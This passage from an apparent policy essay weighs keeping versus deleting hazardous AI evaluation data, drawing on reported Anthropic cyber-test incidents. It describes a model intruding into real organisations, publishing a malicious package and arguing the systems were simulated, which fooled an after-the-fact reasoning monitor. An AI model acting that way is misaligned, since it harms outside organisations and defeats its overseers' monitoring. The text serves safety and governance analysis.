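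The standard conflicts most clearly with the Forum's tiers over elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe their techniques in enough detail for readers to judge what a low score means. The Forum reserves those details for trusted networks, although it acknowledges that many experts wanted them to be public. It suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent and general principles, such as the use of tools. The hours would show how much effort went into a test, but not whether the testers used the time well.

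The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The public needs good evidence for that claim, and publishing details seems safer if the model failed the test. But training data from a failed test can still be harmful, because it might work better on a stronger model a year later.

McCaslin and colleagues offer a way around the conflict. A developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. This is probably the best available compromise, but the public has to trust the independent body, which also holds a copy of the material.

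### Why old records can be worth keeping

Most reasons for keeping material are predictable, such as checking a score, comparing a later model on the same tasks or retraining a filter. A team can decide in advance which files it will need for these purposes and delete the rest, but it can't do the same for investigating accidents, because nobody knows beforehand which record will matter.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how useful old transcripts can be. The company began its search on 23 July and by the next day had found the three intrusions described earlier, in six of the 141,006 test runs. The earliest intrusion dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication hadn't noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them without the transcripts.

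In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

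A short deletion deadline would have hidden some of these incidents. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, the April runs would have been gone before the search began. A six-month limit would have kept the April runs but erased the January run before anyone found it in August.

The full transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious package, from several points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. They could not have done this with only a one-page summary of the run. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic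 concluded that the model had behaved recklessly and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to test new monitoring systems. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic published the transcript of that incident so that other researchers could build on the analysis. It had withheld the others in July to protect the affected organisations.

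The search's success is partly embarrassing for Anthropic, because the evidence had been in its own records for months. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that the company found the intrusions "because they started looking for them". Keeping records that nobody reads does little to protect anyone and still carries the risk of a leak.

### What deletion can and can't achieve

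In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that their drug-design model had proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. They noted that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

Anyone with the same model and know-how could recreate a deleted list within a day, so its owners lose almost nothing by deleting it. Deletion still protects against a thief who has neither the model nor the know-how. Researchers therefore have little reason to keep output like this once they have counted and checked it.

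Expert demonstrations are at the other extreme. Deleting them achieves the most, but they are also the files their owners are most reluctant to lose. If specialists took months to write them, deleting every copy would force an attacker to find similar specialists and start again. The testers would have to do the same if they needed the demonstrations for a later model.

Deletion is also hard to prove. A company can show that a file is no longer in a particular folder, but to show that no copy exists anywhere, it needs a complete list of places to look. Backups often bundle many projects together, so removing one file may be impractical until the whole backup expires. A vendor can sign a statement that it has deleted its copies, but the client has to trust the vendor, and the vendor has to trust that its specialists have deleted any copies on their home computers.

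Anthropic's missing transcripts show how incomplete such a list can be, even within one company. Anthropic had strong reasons to find the records but still overlooked a set of them. If it had been trying to delete its transcripts, the same oversight would have left that set in storage while the company believed it had deleted everything.

Models trained on the data may retain what they learned even after the file is deleted. The developer can delete those models too, or try unlearning. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to the open model Yi-34B, the model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. But its score on an ordinary virology test also fell, from 56.6% to 27.7%, so the method also removed a lot of harmless knowledge.

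The removal was not permanent either. Li and colleagues used their method to remove knowledge of hacking from another open model, but its performance recovered after they fine-tuned it on text about computing. Unlearning is therefore more useful for a closed model, whose developer can control further training, than for one that anybody can download and retrain.

### Ways to reduce the hazard, and their costs

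The simplest measure is to limit how much hazardous material testing produces. Testers can use harmless stand-ins, as WMDP does, and stop once a result is clear. If a model already crosses the danger threshold with basic tools, they don't need a thousand expert demonstrations to confirm it. But if it falls just short, better training might have pushed it over, which is why METR asked OpenAI for more training data in the gpt-oss review.

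Testers can also separate the method from the content. A team might publish its scoring software and statistics but keep the names of pathogens and the answers in a locked file. Other researchers could then reuse the method with their own questions. Someone with the right expertise has to check every redaction, though, because the remaining text may reveal what is missing. This separation works less well for scaffolds whose code follows the order in which an expert would check things, since removing the hazardous part may make the software useless.

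Another option is to give the material to a single trusted custodian. Developers would send it their models, and it would run the test and return the scores without releasing the questions. This could replace many scattered copies with one or two. But developers would have to wait their turn and trust the custodian with unreleased models. Like any shared evaluator, the custodian could also repeat one mistake across many tests. For example, the same outside firm built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

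For the most hazardous material, specialists and testers could work inside a secure facility, on computers that never connect to the internet, and leave their notes there. This would eliminate most of the accidental copies, such as those on laptops and in a hosting company's logs. It is expensive and slow, and some good specialists won't want to travel to the facility for weeks. Somebody also has to check that the computers really are isolated. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they had no internet access.

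Marker strings help to trace a leak. The owner puts a different random string in each copy of a file. If one of the strings turns up online, or a model can recite it, the owner knows which copy leaked. The researchers who sent fake passwords to AI services used the same idea. Markers take almost no effort to add, but finding none doesn't prove that nothing leaked. A thief who notices a marker can delete it, and it disappears if someone has a model rewrite the file as synthetic examples.

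Expiry dates address the tendency to keep files because nobody has decided to delete them. Each file gets a deletion date when it is created, and a named person has to give a reason for extending that date. The main drawbacks are that evidence about old accidents is lost and that testers may be unable to compare later tests with earlier ones. For exploits, it makes more sense to set a date for ending secrecy than for deleting the file, as Anthropic's disclosure policy does.

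### Deciding what to do with a dataset

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has finished its test. It still has twelve copies of a file containing 1,000 expert demonstrations of a difficult step in a dangerous biological process. It cannot publish the file, which is training data and belongs in the Forum's third tier. It can still publish the number of demonstrations, the experts' general qualifications, how much the training improved the model and a sample with the dangerous parts blacked out.

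The harder choice is between keeping the file for another year and deleting it. Suppose that commissioning a replacement would cost $400,000 and that there is a 50% chance of needing one within the year. Keeping the file then saves $200,000 on average. If the developer keeps only two copies, the chance of a leak is about 2%, using the same made-up leak rate as before. Keeping the file is worthwhile if

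0.02 × *H* < $200,000, or *H* < $10 million

where *H* is the average harm from a leak. If the worst plausible attack would cost $10 billion, the limit corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leak leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. With all twelve copies, the chance of a leak in the year rises to about 11%, and the limit on *H* falls to about $1.8 million.

These figures are invented, and nobody can say whether the true chance of an attack is above or below 1 in 1,000. Deletion also carries risk, because commissioning the work again would create new drafts and new copies at a vendor. But whatever the true chance is, getting rid of the ten extra copies reduces the risk with very little downside, so the developer should do that immediately, starting with the laptop and the vendor.

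The developer could then leave one copy and one backup of the demonstrations with a custodian until it has tested its next model, but for no more than a year. If the demonstrations barely improved the model in the test, the developer has little reason to keep them. If they improved it a lot, they are valuable for the next test but also more dangerous if stolen, so someone outside the testing team should have to approve any extension.

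When the date comes, the developer can delete the demonstrations and keep a cryptographic hash of the file. If a suspicious file appears online later, the developer can use the hash to check whether it is an exact copy, but the hash won't match a version changed by even one character. The filter that the developer's safeguards team trained on the demonstrations can stay in use, but the team will need other examples to retrain it.

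### Deciding what to do with transcripts

Suppose a hacking test has produced 1,600 transcripts. The model failed in 1,400 of them and solved a practice puzzle in 197. In the other three, it found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in real software.

The three exploits are the most urgent. The testers should report the flaws to the software's maintainers and restrict access to the transcripts until users have had time to install the fixes. The testers could then publish the technical details, and the transcripts would be no more sensitive than the other 197.

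The 197 transcripts of solved puzzles could serve as training examples for another model, so the testers should move them to storage that training programs can't read. This matters less if solutions to the puzzles are already online.

The transcripts of the 1,400 failures may contain evidence of an accident, even though they seem the obvious ones to delete. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model turned to real organisations after failing to reach the simulated target. The testers should therefore search all 1,600 transcripts for signs of internet access as soon as the test ends, instead of waiting for another company to report an accident.

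Removing sensitive details before storage could destroy evidence. Anthropic's widest search began by looking for internet addresses, which are the sort of detail a cautious editor would black out. It would be better to seal the complete originals with a custodian and make an edited version for everyday use. Two years would be a reasonable first limit on storage, since Anthropic took at least six months to find the January intrusion and might have taken much longer if OpenAI's accident hadn't prompted it to look.

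The same limit would be too long for transcripts of a biology test in which the model only answered written questions. Without tools or a network connection, the model couldn't have broken into anything, so there is no hidden intrusion to look for. Its correct answers may stay hazardous for decades. Once a reviewer has checked the grading, the testers could keep the scores and delete the answers.
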